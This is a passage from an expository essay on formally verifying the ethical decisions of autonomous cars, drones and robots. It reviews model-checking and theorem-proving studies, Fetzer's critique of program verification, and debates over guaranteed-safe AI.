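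Govindarajulu and Bringsjord think their stronger doctrine already covers this one, since dropping the ban on harmful means leaves the ban on harmful intentions. In their simulations, however, the push failed only F4, the ban on harmful means. Dropping that clause would permit the push and also let the car stop against the pedestrian. To allow the loop but not the push, the logic would need a finer account of intention than an agent's obligations provide.

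Self-sacrifice is another exception. A soldier who falls on a grenade uses harm to his own body as a means to protect others, yet most people admire him. Bringsjord's laboratory later extended its formalization to such cases after finding that the standard doctrine did not match people's behavior when they could sacrifice themselves.

An empty car could use such an exception to drive into a wall and spare a pedestrian. If the car carried passengers, it would sacrifice them too. Patrick Lin describes a car on a cliffside road that meets a school bus in its lane and might drive over the edge to save the children. An axiom that permits self-sacrifice would have to mention passengers, who may not have agreed to be sacrificed.

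## Checking the decision procedure before the system is used

A proof produced while the car is driving covers only one decision, whichever ethical axioms the engineers choose. Engineers can instead write a program that follows an ethical rule and prove, before anyone rides in the car, that it will follow that rule for any sensor readings.

Engineers can spend days on a proof before the car is used, and if the attempt fails, they can repair the program while the car is still in the workshop. But the proof has to cover every input, including combinations that nobody expects.

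### How a model checker examines a program

Most of this work concerns *BDI agents*, programs built around beliefs, desires and intentions. A belief is a stored statement about the world, such as "the next lane is clear", and it may be false. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal the program is pursuing. The program repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, picks a rule whose condition matches its beliefs and goals, and carries out the action in that rule.

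Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues use a model checker for such programs called AJPF. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, compare the method to exhaustive testing:

1. The engineers list every piece of information that the program receives from outside.
2. The checker runs the program until it asks for some of this information.
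3. The checker supplies one possible combination and lets the program continue.
4. When the program finishes, or reaches a state that the checker has already examined, the checker goes back to the last request and supplies a different combination.
5. If the required property fails in any run, the checker reports that run as a counterexample.

Suppose a simple car program can brake, swerve or keep going, and receives a label of "harmless" or "harmful" for each action. It brakes if braking is harmless, and otherwise it swerves. The property to check is that it chooses a harmful action only when all three are harmful. There are eight combinations of labels, and the program passes in seven. It fails in the eighth, where only keeping going is harmless but the program swerves. This could happen if the object ahead is a plastic bag, a truck is close behind and the next lane is full. The model checker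 will find this combination, even though a test driver might never meet it.

This kind of search needs a finite number of inputs. A distance can take infinitely many values, so engineers usually replace measurements with a few labels or comparisons. The check starts from these labels or comparisons, after other software has produced them.

### An aircraft that has to land

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) apply the method to an unmanned aircraft. They assume that the aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical, so the aircraft uses ethical reasoning only when something unexpected happens and no ordinary plan works. A planner then proposes new plans, and the agent chooses among them.

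The agent has a ranked list of principles. For an emergency landing, the worst violation is harming people, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. It prefers plans that violate the fewest principles, in both number and gravity. Dennis and Fisher list four possible landing sites:

| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Do not damage property |
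| Field with overhead power lines | Do not damage property |
| Field containing people | Do not harm people |

The model checker tried every combination of available sites, of which there are 15 if at least one is available. It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft lands on the road only if it has no empty field. The general property is that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". An agent that mistakes a field of picnickers for an empty one and lands there still satisfies the property.

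The policy does not distinguish the road from the power lines, because both violate the same principle once. But the field with power lines may also have other aircraft on the ground. If that difference matters, the engineers need a more detailed list of principles, and checking against the existing list will not reveal this.

Bremner and colleagues also point out that the aircraft was hypothetical and that its program was written in a special-purpose language. The result shows that the method works on a small ethical agent, but it provides no evidence about software used in real aircraft.

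### A robot that keeps people out of a hole

Alan Winfield and colleagues built a real robot with a *consequence engine*, software that simulates each available action and evaluates the result. The robot heads for a target while people, played in the experiments by other small robots, walk toward a hole. It can make them change course by getting in their way. The researchers suggested scoring each outcome 0 if the person or robot is safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall. When there was one person, the robot always saved them. When there were two, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of runs and both in 9 percent.

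In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine in a form that AJPF could check. The new version adds up the scores for people under each action and keeps only the actions with the lowest total. It then filters those actions in the same way using the robot's score. If several remain, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its target.

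The first check of the engine used a simulated world, a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle. The robot can reach any square in one step, and each of the two people has a 50 percent chance of moving toward the hole at each step. The checker proved that the robot always reaches its target. It could not prove that nobody falls in, because sometimes the hole is between the robot and the person.

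It did prove a narrower property, that a person never falls in if the robot believes that they are in danger and that it has a safe path to them. But a second model checker, which calculates probabilities, found that one of the two people has a 71.875 percent chance of falling in. The robot's first move is always to a far corner, which puts the hole between it and that person. By the time it detects the danger, it has no safe path, so the proved property doesn't apply.

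The 2015 paper acknowledges that the engine simulates only one action ahead, so it can choose an action that is harmless now but leaves only harmful actions available later.

Dennis and colleagues also checked the engine without the grid. They gave it four unnamed actions, each with any combination of four outcomes (a person falls, a person collides with something, the robot falls, or the robot collides), which makes 2¹⁶, or 65,536, combinations. They used the checker to prove that the engine selects an action that lets a person fall only if every other action would too.

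This proof covers at most one fall and one collision among people for each action. With the suggested scores, three collisions would total 12 and one fall 10, so an engine that added the scores could let someone fall to avoid three collisions, which would violate the property. One could defend that choice, but the engineers should know that their program might make it.

### A robot that obeys Asimov's laws

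Bremner and colleagues went further and checked the ethical software of a working robot, written in the programming language Python. The software follows Isaac Asimov's three laws, which require a robot to protect people from harm, then to obey orders, then to protect itself. Bremner and colleagues chose these laws because they are simple and well known, not because they consider them a good ethical code.

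About once a second, the robot simulates the tasks its ordinary software suggests. If all of them would leave a person too close to danger, a planner adds three points where the robot could block the person's path. The ethical software then compares tasks first by the person's distance from danger, then by the robot's distance from the place it was told to go, and last by the robot's own distance from danger.

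The experiments used two small humanoid robots in a 3 m by 2.5 m arena, with one playing the person. In one run, this "person" ordered the other robot to walk to a dangerous object and itself set off toward it. The robot disobeyed until it had blocked the person's path, then carried out the order. Bremner and colleagues report one run of each experiment as representative of several.

They then used AJPF to check the comparison software on a desktop computer:

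| Tasks compared | Assumptions | States | Time for each property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None | Unknown | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Comparisons form no cycles | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

Without this assumption, the checker tries results that cannot occur, such as task 1 being better than task 2, task 2 better than task 3, and task 3 better than task 1. The program then finds no best task and chooses nothing. Bremner and colleagues excluded such cycles, which is reasonable because the comparisons come from distances and times, which don't form cycles.

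They consider three tasks sufficient because the planner adds three. But in the rescue experiments the robot compared five: two objects and three interception points. The result very probably extends to five, since the selected task has to beat each of the others and each law compares only two tasks at a time. A short general proof could establish this for any number of tasks. Exhaustive search is poorly suited to this because going from two tasks to three multiplied the number of states by more than 1,400.

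AJPF also did not run the Python program itself. Bremner and colleagues wrote software that automatically translates the ethical rules into a form AJPF can run. This is safer than translating by hand, but an error in the translator could still make the checked program differ from the one in the robot.

### Proving it with a theorem prover instead

Mermet and Simon, in *Formal Verification of Ethical Properties in Multiagent Systems*, prefer theorem provers because the number of states can quickly become too large for a model checker. A prover can reason about all values of a variable at once. But, as in the car example, a prover's failure to find a proof does not show that none exists.

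Mermet and Simon also object that the consequence engine considers ethics only when it chooses between actions. They want to prove ethical properties of the agent's whole behavior. Their moral rules limit the values a variable may have in a certain context, and an ethical rule ranks the moral rules in case they conflict. Two of their examples are for cars:

- **Caution.** If there is ice on the road, drive at no more than 30 km/h.
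- **Respect for other drivers.** On a highway, drive at no less than 80 km/h.

Suppose one rule requires a car to drive at most 30 km/h on ice, and another requires at least 80 km/h on a highway. No speed satisfies both rules on an icy highway. If caution has priority, the method keeps the limit on ice and applies the 80 km/h minimum only to highways without ice, so the program can satisfy the resulting conditions. Where both rules apply and some value satisfies both, the program must choose such a value.

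A prover could then establish that a car always meets these conditions. But such a car would drive at 80 km/h into a stationary line of traffic on a dry highway, because neither rule mentions other vehicles. The method resolves conflicts between the rules people write down, so people still have to notice which rules are missing.

### A car that chooses what to hit

Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues used AJPF to check a program for a driverless taxi in *A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (2017). The taxi moves around a grid, picks up passengers and avoids stationary obstacles. If obstacles surround it on three sides, a collision may be unavoidable. Each obstacle is labelled low, moderate or high according to the damage that hitting it would cause.

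AJPF checked whether, in an unavoidable collision, the taxi chooses a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and otherwise a moderate-damage one if available. The published check covers one ride with three obstacles. AJPF explored 25,465 states, with a longest run of 444 steps, and the property held for every combination of labels.

The labels refer to damage to the *vehicle*. This choice does little harm in the model, which has no people among its obstacles. On a real road it would be a terrible rule, because a pedestrian would count as a low-damage obstacle and a wall as a high-damage one. The verified property would then require the taxi to hit the pedestrian rather than the wall.

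Fernandes and colleagues describe this as the first result of a longer project and say they are not yet concerned with real-world interactions. Their taxi also cannot reduce the damage by braking.

### What a car ought to do, according to its own numbers

In the studies above, researchers wrote down the ethical ranking and checked that a program follows it. Many controllers, however, have no explicit ethical rules and are designed only to maximize numerical values. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas calculate which obligations follow from those values.

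They use John Horty's *dominance act utilitarianism*. Time is a branching tree in which each path, or *history*, is one complete way the future could go, and each history has a value. An action narrows the future to a set of histories, because other agents and chance determine the rest. One action *dominates* another if it is at least as good whatever the other agents do, and better in some case. An action is *optimal* if no other action dominates it. The definition of obligation is then:

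The agent ought to see to it that *A* ⟺ every optimal action guarantees *A*

Consider again the car with two passengers and a pedestrian in the next lane. With the harm figures from before, written as negative values, the possible results are:

| Action | Pedestrian steps aside | Pedestrian stays |
|---|---|---|
| Keep going | −80 | −80 |
| Brake | −10 | −10 |
| Swerve | 0 | −100 |

Braking dominates keeping going. Neither braking nor swerving dominates the other, so both are optimal. The car therefore has no obligation to brake and none to swerve, but it ought not to keep going, because both optimal actions rule that out. If there were no pedestrian, swerving would always have the value 0, and the car ought to swerve.

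The model checker works on an *automaton*, a diagram of states connected by actions, with a number on each connection. To find out whether an agent has an obligation, it does the following:

1. For each action available now, it builds a copy of the automaton that begins with that action.
2. It calculates the best and worst values that can follow.
3. It discards an action if even its best result is worse than the worst result of some other action.
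4. For each remaining action, an ordinary model checker tests whether *A* holds in every possible future.

If *A* passes for all the remaining actions, the agent has the obligation. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas emphasize that having the obligation does not mean the agent meets it.

They tried this on a published controller for joining and leaving a highway. An obligation never to collide fails in every state except the one in which the car has safely given up trying to join. It fails because a reckless driver could hit the car whatever it does, and this definition obliges an agent to ensure only what it can guarantee alone. All the drivers have to avoid collisions together. This is reasonable as a claim about guarantees, but few people would conclude that a car on a highway has no duty to avoid crashes. Engineers who use this logic have to state more modest duties.

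In a modified version, the other driver avoids collisions unless the car refuses to yield. If yielding has a high enough value, the car is obligated not to collide in the next step. When Shea-Blymyer and Abbas changed the numbers so that refusing to yield was also optimal, this obligation disappeared and the car gained permission to drive aggressively. With another set of values, courteous cruising became the only optimal action, and the car lost its permission to leave the highway early, which would be a problem for an ambulance. The checker is useful because such consequences are hard to see by reading the numbers.

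A car that misses its first chance to fulfill an obligation could also lose the obligation. Suppose someone ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and doesn't go today. Most people would conclude that they ought to go tomorrow. In this logic, that conclusion always follows if staying home today was optimal. If it wasn't, the obligation may disappear unless the model meets a further condition.

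### Testing Mobileye's rules

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also used the logic to examine Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, Mobileye's rules for self-driving cars. They set aside the safe-distance formula and formalized the rules that are stated in words, such as "right-of-way is given, not taken". They left out two rules they considered too vague, one on areas with limited visibility and one on avoiding an accident when doing so causes no other accident.

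Even the right-of-way rule was hard to formalize. The first version obliges a car either not to proceed or to have the right-of-way from everyone. If a car slides into a junction on a wet road and cannot stop, it can no longer meet the first condition, so the rule would require it to make everyone else give way, which is unreasonable.

They replaced this with "if the car does not have the right-of-way, it does not proceed". But that is logically equivalent to "the car has the right-of-way or it does not proceed", so the sliding car still has the same unreasonable duty. A form they suggest for rear-end collisions would work better. It only requires the car not to *deliberately* cause a collision, which the car satisfies automatically when the collision is unavoidable.

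Their main criticism concerns accidents between other vehicles. Under Mobileye's rules, a car is responsible only for potential accidents between itself and another car. But a car could cross two lanes so suddenly that a startled driver veers into someone else. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret the rules as allowing the car not to refrain from bringing about such an accident. In Horty's logic, refraining from refraining is equivalent to doing:

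[*α* sees to it that ¬(*α* sees to it that ¬(*α* sees to it that *φ*))] ≡ [*α* sees to it that *φ*]

Here *α* is the car, *φ* is the accident, and "sees to it" implies that the car could have done otherwise. The rules would therefore allow the car to bring about the accident.

The equivalence is a theorem, but its application to Mobileye's rules is open to question. A rule that assigns no blame for something does not necessarily permit it, since traffic law may still forbid it. "Sees to it" is also too strong for the example, because suddenly crossing two lanes doesn't guarantee a crash between the other two cars. An alert driver might avoid it. The argument strictly covers only accidents that the car makes certain, whereas most dangerous driving makes accidents more likely. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas have still found a real gap in the rules, though one can see it without the logic.

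### Which property should engineers verify?

A property like "the system always does the right thing" would be ideal, but nobody can write it as a formula, since people disagree about what is right. Dennis and Fisher propose two kinds of property that engineers can state:

- **Correct implementation.** The program always chooses the least unethical option according to its theory.
- **Correct rules.** In a scenario where people agree on the answer, the program chooses that answer.

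The check of the Asimov robot is of the first kind. The taxi example shows that such a check is not enough, because a program can implement a bad rule perfectly. Testing a scenario with a pedestrian and a wall would have exposed the problem immediately.

Dennis and Fisher's smart home, which did not evacuate people during a fire at night, is an example of the second kind. They tried to verify that it always evacuates people in a fire, regardless of the time or other conditions. A trial at noon would have missed the fault because people can see without the lights in daylight. Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against relying on approval from the people affected. Those people could have read the home's values and causal rules, found each one sensible, and still approved a system that would not evacuate them during a fire at night.

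Scenario checks cover only situations that someone has thought of. Engineers can reduce this weakness by making the scenarios general. For example, "The car never steers toward a person to avoid damaging property" covers far more cases than a single example with one pedestrian and one wall.

Engineers can also write the wrong formula. Two of the three formulas that Bremner and colleagues print for Asimov's laws don't match their explanations. The first law's formula swaps the two tasks, so it would be false whenever the robot chose a task because it was safer for the person. The third law's formula swaps the person's danger and the robot's danger. It is true only because its condition never occurs, so it wouldn't show whether the robot protects itself. These are probably printing errors, but a model checker would accept the third law's formula, so engineers should confirm that the condition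 of each property can occur.

A single check in the factory is not enough if a system learns its users' values after delivery. Dennis and Fisher suggest that such a system could store the learned values as explicit rules, recheck them against standard scenarios and warn people if the rules conflict with ordinary ethics.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

*A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) applies *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be partly true, to ethical decision models. Its example is a care robot whose patient refuses medicine. The robot uses the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition to estimate the risk of physical harm. It then accepts the refusal, tries again later or tries again immediately.

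They translated the rules into a *Petri net*, a diagram that shows which statements lead to which others, and searched it for missing, contradictory, circular and redundant rules. They found none, but when they compared the rules with a reference model intended as a standard for domain experts, they discovered that the robot ignored the long-term consequences of skipping the medicine. Rules without structural errors can therefore still omit something ethically important.

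After adding this factor, they tested two reference cases, each of which required a statement to be more than 0.7 true. In the first, "the risk is high" reached 0.72. In the second, they calculated only 0.64 for "try again later". Their method actually required multiplying once more by the second rule's certainty of 0.8, which gives about 0.51. No patient could pass the second test, because two rules with a certainty of 0.8 can never yield more than 0.64, so the fault is in the certainty figures or the 0.7 threshold.

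Dyoub and Lisi have implemented only the part that estimates risk. Their paper presents a method that found errors in a small set of rules, but it does not demonstrate a working ethical robot.

In *Formal Raising*, Drechsler and Plump (2026) propose using explicit ethical properties from the start of an AI model's development. A program would evaluate possible actions against these properties, and developers would turn the results into training examples and feedback. So far they have written a small C program that compares actions people have already labeled, but they have not trained a model this way.

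Each property has a priority. The program compares two actions at the highest priority first and moves down until it finds a difference. For example, if an attacker asks where someone is, telling the truth endangers a life (priority 100), while lying violates truthfulness (priority 50). The program therefore selects the lie, without needing a special exception for lies that save lives. Properties marked as strict take precedence over all others. If two actions violate exactly the same properties, the program reports that it cannot decide.

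The labels are only "yes" or "no", which can lead to bad choices. Suppose one action endangers ten people, and another endangers one person and also discloses private information. Both actions violate the protection of life, so they tie at priority 100. If nothing else differs, the program breaks the tie on privacy (priority 40) and chooses the action that endangers ten people. Drechsler and Plump recognize that later versions may need thresholds and uncertainty. Adding a count of the people in danger would be even more urgent.

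In 2026, Ghosh and Smith applied model checking to a drone whose actions are obligatory, permissible or forbidden depending on the context. The research has also spread beyond robots that choose between physical actions. In 2025, T. V. Priya and Shrisha Rao combined deontic and temporal logic and used theorem provers to examine the fairness and explainability of systems that predict reoffending and assess loans.

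### What the checks take as given

Every one of these results depends on three things that the checked program receives from elsewhere.

The decision procedure can choose only among the options it receives. The Asimov robot's planner selects interception points by a rule of thumb designed for one particular arena, and Bremner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule would not generalize well. Similarly, if engineers verify a car's program for continuing, braking and swerving, the car will never brake and steer at the same time, even when that would be the best option.

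The ethical labels also come from outside. Drechsler and Plump give the example of an assistant that puts misleading emotional pressure on a user. Their program rejects this behavior if it is labeled manipulative, but cannot determine from the conversation whether the behavior is manipulative. For the aircraft, other software has to establish that there are people in a field.

Finally, a person or a program has to predict what each option will cause. The Asimov robot's simulator assumes that people walk in a straight line toward an object and don't know which objects are dangerous. In the rescue experiments, its estimates of walking times were inaccurate, so the robot reached the "person" from the side instead of waiting in the "person's" path. The rescue still succeeded because the robot kept revising its plan, which a car has much less time to do.

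Fisher said in a 2015 talk that verifying the agent establishes "not what system does, but what it tries to do", and why. Engineers can monitor some of the assumptions while the system runs. For instance, a monitor could detect a cycle in the robot's comparisons. It would be much harder to detect that the planner has left out the best option, because nothing in the program's inputs would show that the option existed.

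## What the proof guarantees about outcomes

A proof in a sound logic guarantees that if every premise is true, the conclusion is true. For the swerve, the premises are P1 to P4, F1 to F4, E1 and E2, and the conclusion is that the car ought to swerve. This obligation does not guarantee that everyone will escape injury.

If a premise is false, the proof no longer guarantees the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. Suppose the friction coefficient is 0.5 instead of 0.7. P4 is then false, but the swerve still clears the obstacle, and braking would end in a crash at about 14 m/s. The car still ought to swerve, as long as the next lane is clear for 38 m instead of 33 m.

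### The steps that predict something

According to the swerve proof, if the car swerved, it would miss the obstacle (step 5, which relies on P1, P2, P4, F2 and F3) and hit nothing else (step 6, which relies on P3 and F4). Neither step uses an ethical axiom, so rejecting E2 gives no reason to doubt these predictions.

Both steps begin with "if the car swerves". To predict what will actually happen, an engineer has to add the premise that it does:

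P1–P4 + F2–F4 + "the car swerves" ⊢ the car hits nothing

Whether the added premise is true depends on the steering motor and the control software. It does not follow from the conclusion of the original proof, because a car that ought to swerve may fail to.

The prediction covers only the time until the car has straightened out, about 1.6 s after detection. Even without a collision, a hard swerve could injure an unbelted passenger by throwing them against a window. E1 does not account for this because it classifies every action without a collision as harmless.

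### Justified choices and good outcomes

A choice is justified if the car has good grounds for its premises and the choice follows from them. Such a choice can still turn out badly, and a careless one can turn out well:

| | Nobody suffers serious injury | Someone suffers serious injury |
|---|---|---|
| **Justified choice** | The sensors have scanned the next lane. The car swerves into it and passes the obstacle. | The sensors have scanned the next lane, but a truck has just spilled a film of oil that they cannot detect. The car slides into the obstacle. |
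| **Unjustified choice** | Mud covers a sensor, and the software assumes that the lane is clear because it has detected nothing there. The lane happens to be empty. | Mud covers a sensor, and the software makes the same assumption. The car hits a motorcyclist. |

All four cars could have the same valid proof, because the prover received the same formulas each time. To find out whether a choice was justified, an investigator needs to know how the software arrived at P3 and P4.

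The two cars with muddy sensors made the same mistake, yet most people would blame the second car, or at least its manufacturer, much more. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this kind of difference *moral luck*. One of Nagel's examples is a driver who neglected to have the brakes checked and will feel far worse about it if a child runs into the road.

The lucky car is more worrying for engineers because nobody investigates it. If the next lane is occupied 10 percent of the time, nine out of ten cars with this fault will swerve safely. If the log stores each proof with the condition of the sensors, engineers could search it for every time the software accepted P3 with a blocked sensor, whether or not there was a crash.

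### Two meanings of "ought"

In 1991 the philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor who has to choose among three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A would partly relieve it. One of the drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but the doctor cannot tell which one is the cure.

In the *fact-relative* sense of "ought", the doctor ought to prescribe whichever drug would in fact cure the patient. In the *evidence-relative* sense, the doctor ought to prescribe A. The doctor knows for certain that A is not the best drug, so the evidence-relative answer is not just a best guess at the fact-relative one.

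A similar case is a problem for the swerve proof. Suppose there is a lane on each side of the car, one free and one with a pedestrian in it, and a sensor fault prevents the software from telling which is which. With two passengers and the harm figures used earlier, braking causes 10 units of harm. Swerving to a random side has an even chance of hitting the pedestrian and causes 50 units on average, so on the evidence the car ought to brake.

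If engineers add the second swerve to the list of actions in F1, the ethical axioms imply otherwise:

1. Swerving left leads to no collision, or swerving right leads to no collision.
2. Some available action is harmless (1, E1).
3. The car ought to take a harmless action (2, E2).
4. Keeping going and braking are not harmless, so the car takes a harmless action only if it swerves left or right.
5. The car ought to swerve left or right (3, 4).

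Every step of the proof is valid, but a car that acted on the conclusion would risk the pedestrian's life. The original definition of "harmless" referred to what the software predicts, whereas E1 classifies an action by what it leads to, and the prover can use only E1.

The belief operator **B** can express the difference, because these two formulas are not equivalent:

- **B**(∃*a* harmless(*a*)): the car believes that some action is harmless.
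- ∃*a* **B**(harmless(*a*)): there is a particular action that the car believes to be harmless.

When the pedestrian's lane is unknown, the first formula is true and the second is false. If E2 required the second, the prover could not derive that the car ought to swerve, and a further axiom could require the car to brake. This fault does not show up in the original example because both formulas are true there.

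Whether a proof concerns the facts or the evidence therefore depends on how engineers write its premises. With plain premises such as "the obstacle is 22 m ahead", the conclusion is fact-relative, and a misread distance can make it false. If every premise is about what the car believes, the conclusion can be true despite a misreading. But the car with the muddy sensor also believes, unreasonably, that the lane is clear, and an obligation based on such a belief is only *belief-relative*. Most of the model-checking results described earlier are belief-relative, because they establish what an agent chooses given its beliefs.

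An evidence-relative proof needs premises about how well the evidence supports each belief, for example that the distance estimate is within 3 m of the truth in 98 percent of similar situations. It also needs an ethical axiom about which risks the car may take.

### Fetzer's argument against program verification

Long before anyone proposed ethical proofs for cars, computer scientists argued bitterly about whether a proof can guarantee what a physical machine will do. In 1969 Tony Hoare called programming an exact science because one can in principle deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text. In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer replied in *Program verification* that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

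A year later the logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, reported a summary of the argument that three of Fetzer's critics, Bevier, Smith and Young, had written:

1. The purpose of program verification is to provide a mathematical method for guaranteeing the performance of programs.
2. This is possible for algorithms, which a machine cannot execute, but not for programs, which it can.
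3. Trying to guarantee the reliability of programs therefore gains little and may lose much.

Fetzer accepted the summary, provided that the first premise describes what advocates of verification believe. The argument for the second premise is that an algorithm is an abstract object, so a mathematician can prove things about it conclusively. But a computer running a program is a complicated physical system, and people can know how it will behave only from experience, which is never conclusive.

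Bevier, Smith and Young rejected the first premise. They saw verification as a physical science that aims at highly accurate predictions. Fetzer disagreed with this less than his article suggested. In a 1990 online post, *What's Right and Wrong About Charles Martin's Position*, he wrote that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics and had attacked only Hoare's position. His opponent, Charlie Martin, called that position a straw man, but also wrote that Hoare had claimed in print that a proved program no longer needs tests. So at least one prominent person had held a view close to the one Fetzer attacked.

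The second premise is false if "impossible" is taken literally. Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, points out that verification compares a program with a specification, and that some specifications are always true. For example, a one-step proof establishes that a car's program will either swerve or not swerve, whatever happens to the hardware. Such a proof gives buyers no reason to choose the car, because it leaves open whether the car will swerve.

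Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, objects that Fetzer confuses the *program*, a mathematical object, with the *code* that a machine executes. The objection seems unfair, because Fetzer draws nearly the same distinction in different terms. Hähnle's "program" is close to Fetzer's "algorithm", and both Hähnle and Fetzer hold that nobody can formally verify the physical process.

They disagree mainly about how much this matters. Hähnle argues that the tools that turn programs into code introduce very few errors, and that computers detect and correct many faults in memory and communication. Hähnle considers it more important that the mathematical model suits the application. Hähnle's example is a Java procedure that adds 1 to a whole number. Java stores such numbers in 32 bits, so adding 1 to 2,147,483,647 gives −2,147,483,648. A proof that uses ordinary arithmetic would be fine for a car's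 distance in meters but dangerous for a 32-bit clock that counts nanoseconds, which would overflow after about two seconds.

Bringsjord defended program verification in 2015 by arguing that Fetzer's position refutes itself. He compared Fetzer to someone who uses *modus tollens* (the step from "if P then Q" and "not Q" to "not P") to argue that modus tollens is invalid. The idea seems to be that Fetzer's attack is itself an argument that a physical brain has to produce and check, so if unreliable physical causes make every proof about programs worthless, they also undermine the attack. This is a good answer to people who demand certainty from verifiers but not from themselves, but it doesn't answer an investigator who wants evidence that the steering motor works, because that request does not refute itself.

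Barwise's own answer, which is more useful for cars, is that a theorem concerns a mathematical model and applies to the world only as far as the model fits. Mathematicians often forget this while working, an error Barwise calls the Fallacy of Identification. Even Hoare's remark about exact science could refer to either the world or a model. When a reader, Richard Dudley, pointed out that Barwise had left out Hoare's phrase "in any given environment", Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical surroundings or a mathematical model of them.

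Barwise considers models of computers unusually good because people designed the machines and know how they work. Modeling the surroundings and the users is much harder. Fetzer's objection is therefore minor for the car's processor but serious for P3, which depends on what a motorcyclist will do.

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in 1979 that proofs about programs are too long and tedious for people to check the way mathematicians check each other's work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science*. A computer can check them, but the checking program might be wrong. Arkoudas and Bringsjord answered in 2007 that a proof checker can be small enough to be fairly easy to verify.

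The third step of Fetzer's argument is the weakest. As Paulson (2025) observes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, Newton's theorems are also about idealized models, and they were accurate enough to land people on the Moon. Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument works only against someone who wants to abandon testing completely. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test the code assumed to be correct in the proof, the configurations the proof does not cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what people intended. Paulson reports evidence that bugs turn up in unverified code but not in verified code.

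Testing alone can still miss failures that occur only in untested conditions, a weakness Bringsjord and colleagues pointed out in 2006. Paulson gives the example of a car that drives well but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

A similar dispute is now under way about AI systems in general. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose that such systems should come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. It has three components:

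- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the swerve example, the physics and percept premises are the world model, the ethical axioms are the specification, and the theorem prover is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues go further by allowing guarantees to be probabilities, so the verifier does not have to treat uncertain sensor readings as certain. They also want the world model to cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution, as percept premises that give ranges do.

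Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of engineering later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. In their example of a simple empirical guarantee, a self-driving car completes a million miles without needing help, and they conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That conclusion is weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing a million miles without a failure. Engineers would need about three million miles without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one per million. Dalrymple and colleagues note that even that evidence could become outdated if other drivers started to behave more aggressively around the cars.

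Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that such guarantees cannot cover the physical world in the near future. Dickson uses self-driving cars as a test case because lives depend on them and companies have invested heavily in them. Formal methods help verify the cars' software, but no car comes with a proof that it won't crash. Engineers also used formal verification to look for bugs in the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. About half of Mars missions have failed, and according to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 percent.

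Biological outcomes are even harder to predict. Dickson criticizes a proposal to prove that a DNA synthesis machine cannot produce anything harmful, arguing that predicting exactly what a new virus would do would require simulating a human body of about 36 trillion cells for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, welcomes verified software but likewise considers the necessary microbiology far beyond the state of the art.

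A reader responding to Dickson's essay points out that the proposal includes narrower goals, such as a machine that provably cannot synthesize *certain* pathogens. Proving this requires a list of sequences and a model of the machine, but no simulated bodies. The reply is good, but the narrower guarantee is much weaker, because an unlisted harmful sequence would pass.

Dickson's demand for a precise model is also too strong. The braking proofs described earlier need only a limit on how fast a pedestrian can move, not a prediction of where the pedestrian will walk. But a cautious model can make a system useless. A car that had to allow for every pedestrian on the sidewalk jumping in front of it could hardly drive through a city.

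Dickson also objects that a proof describes a certain machine, and someone has to establish that the real machine matches it. A car with worn tires or a replaced sensor may no longer match the car in the proof, so the guarantee depends on regular inspections.

Max Tegmark is more optimistic. He wants the law to forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, just as it forbids the sale of drugs without them. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes an automated method that examined a neural network trained to add numbers, wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and proved that the program adds all numbers correctly. The example is impressive, but it relies on addition having an exact definition. An engineer who extracted a readable program from a pedestrian detector would have no exact definition of a pedestrian to compare it with.

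Work from 2025 and 2026 has made the proposal more concrete but has not settled the dispute. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but acknowledges that verifiable world models are still difficult to build. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn such models themselves, in a form that a verifier can analyze, and cites methods that measure how much accuracy a simplified model loses. A model with a measured error would improve on F3, whose error nobody in the example has measured. For a car, though, a measurement from ordinary driving might not hold in an emergency.

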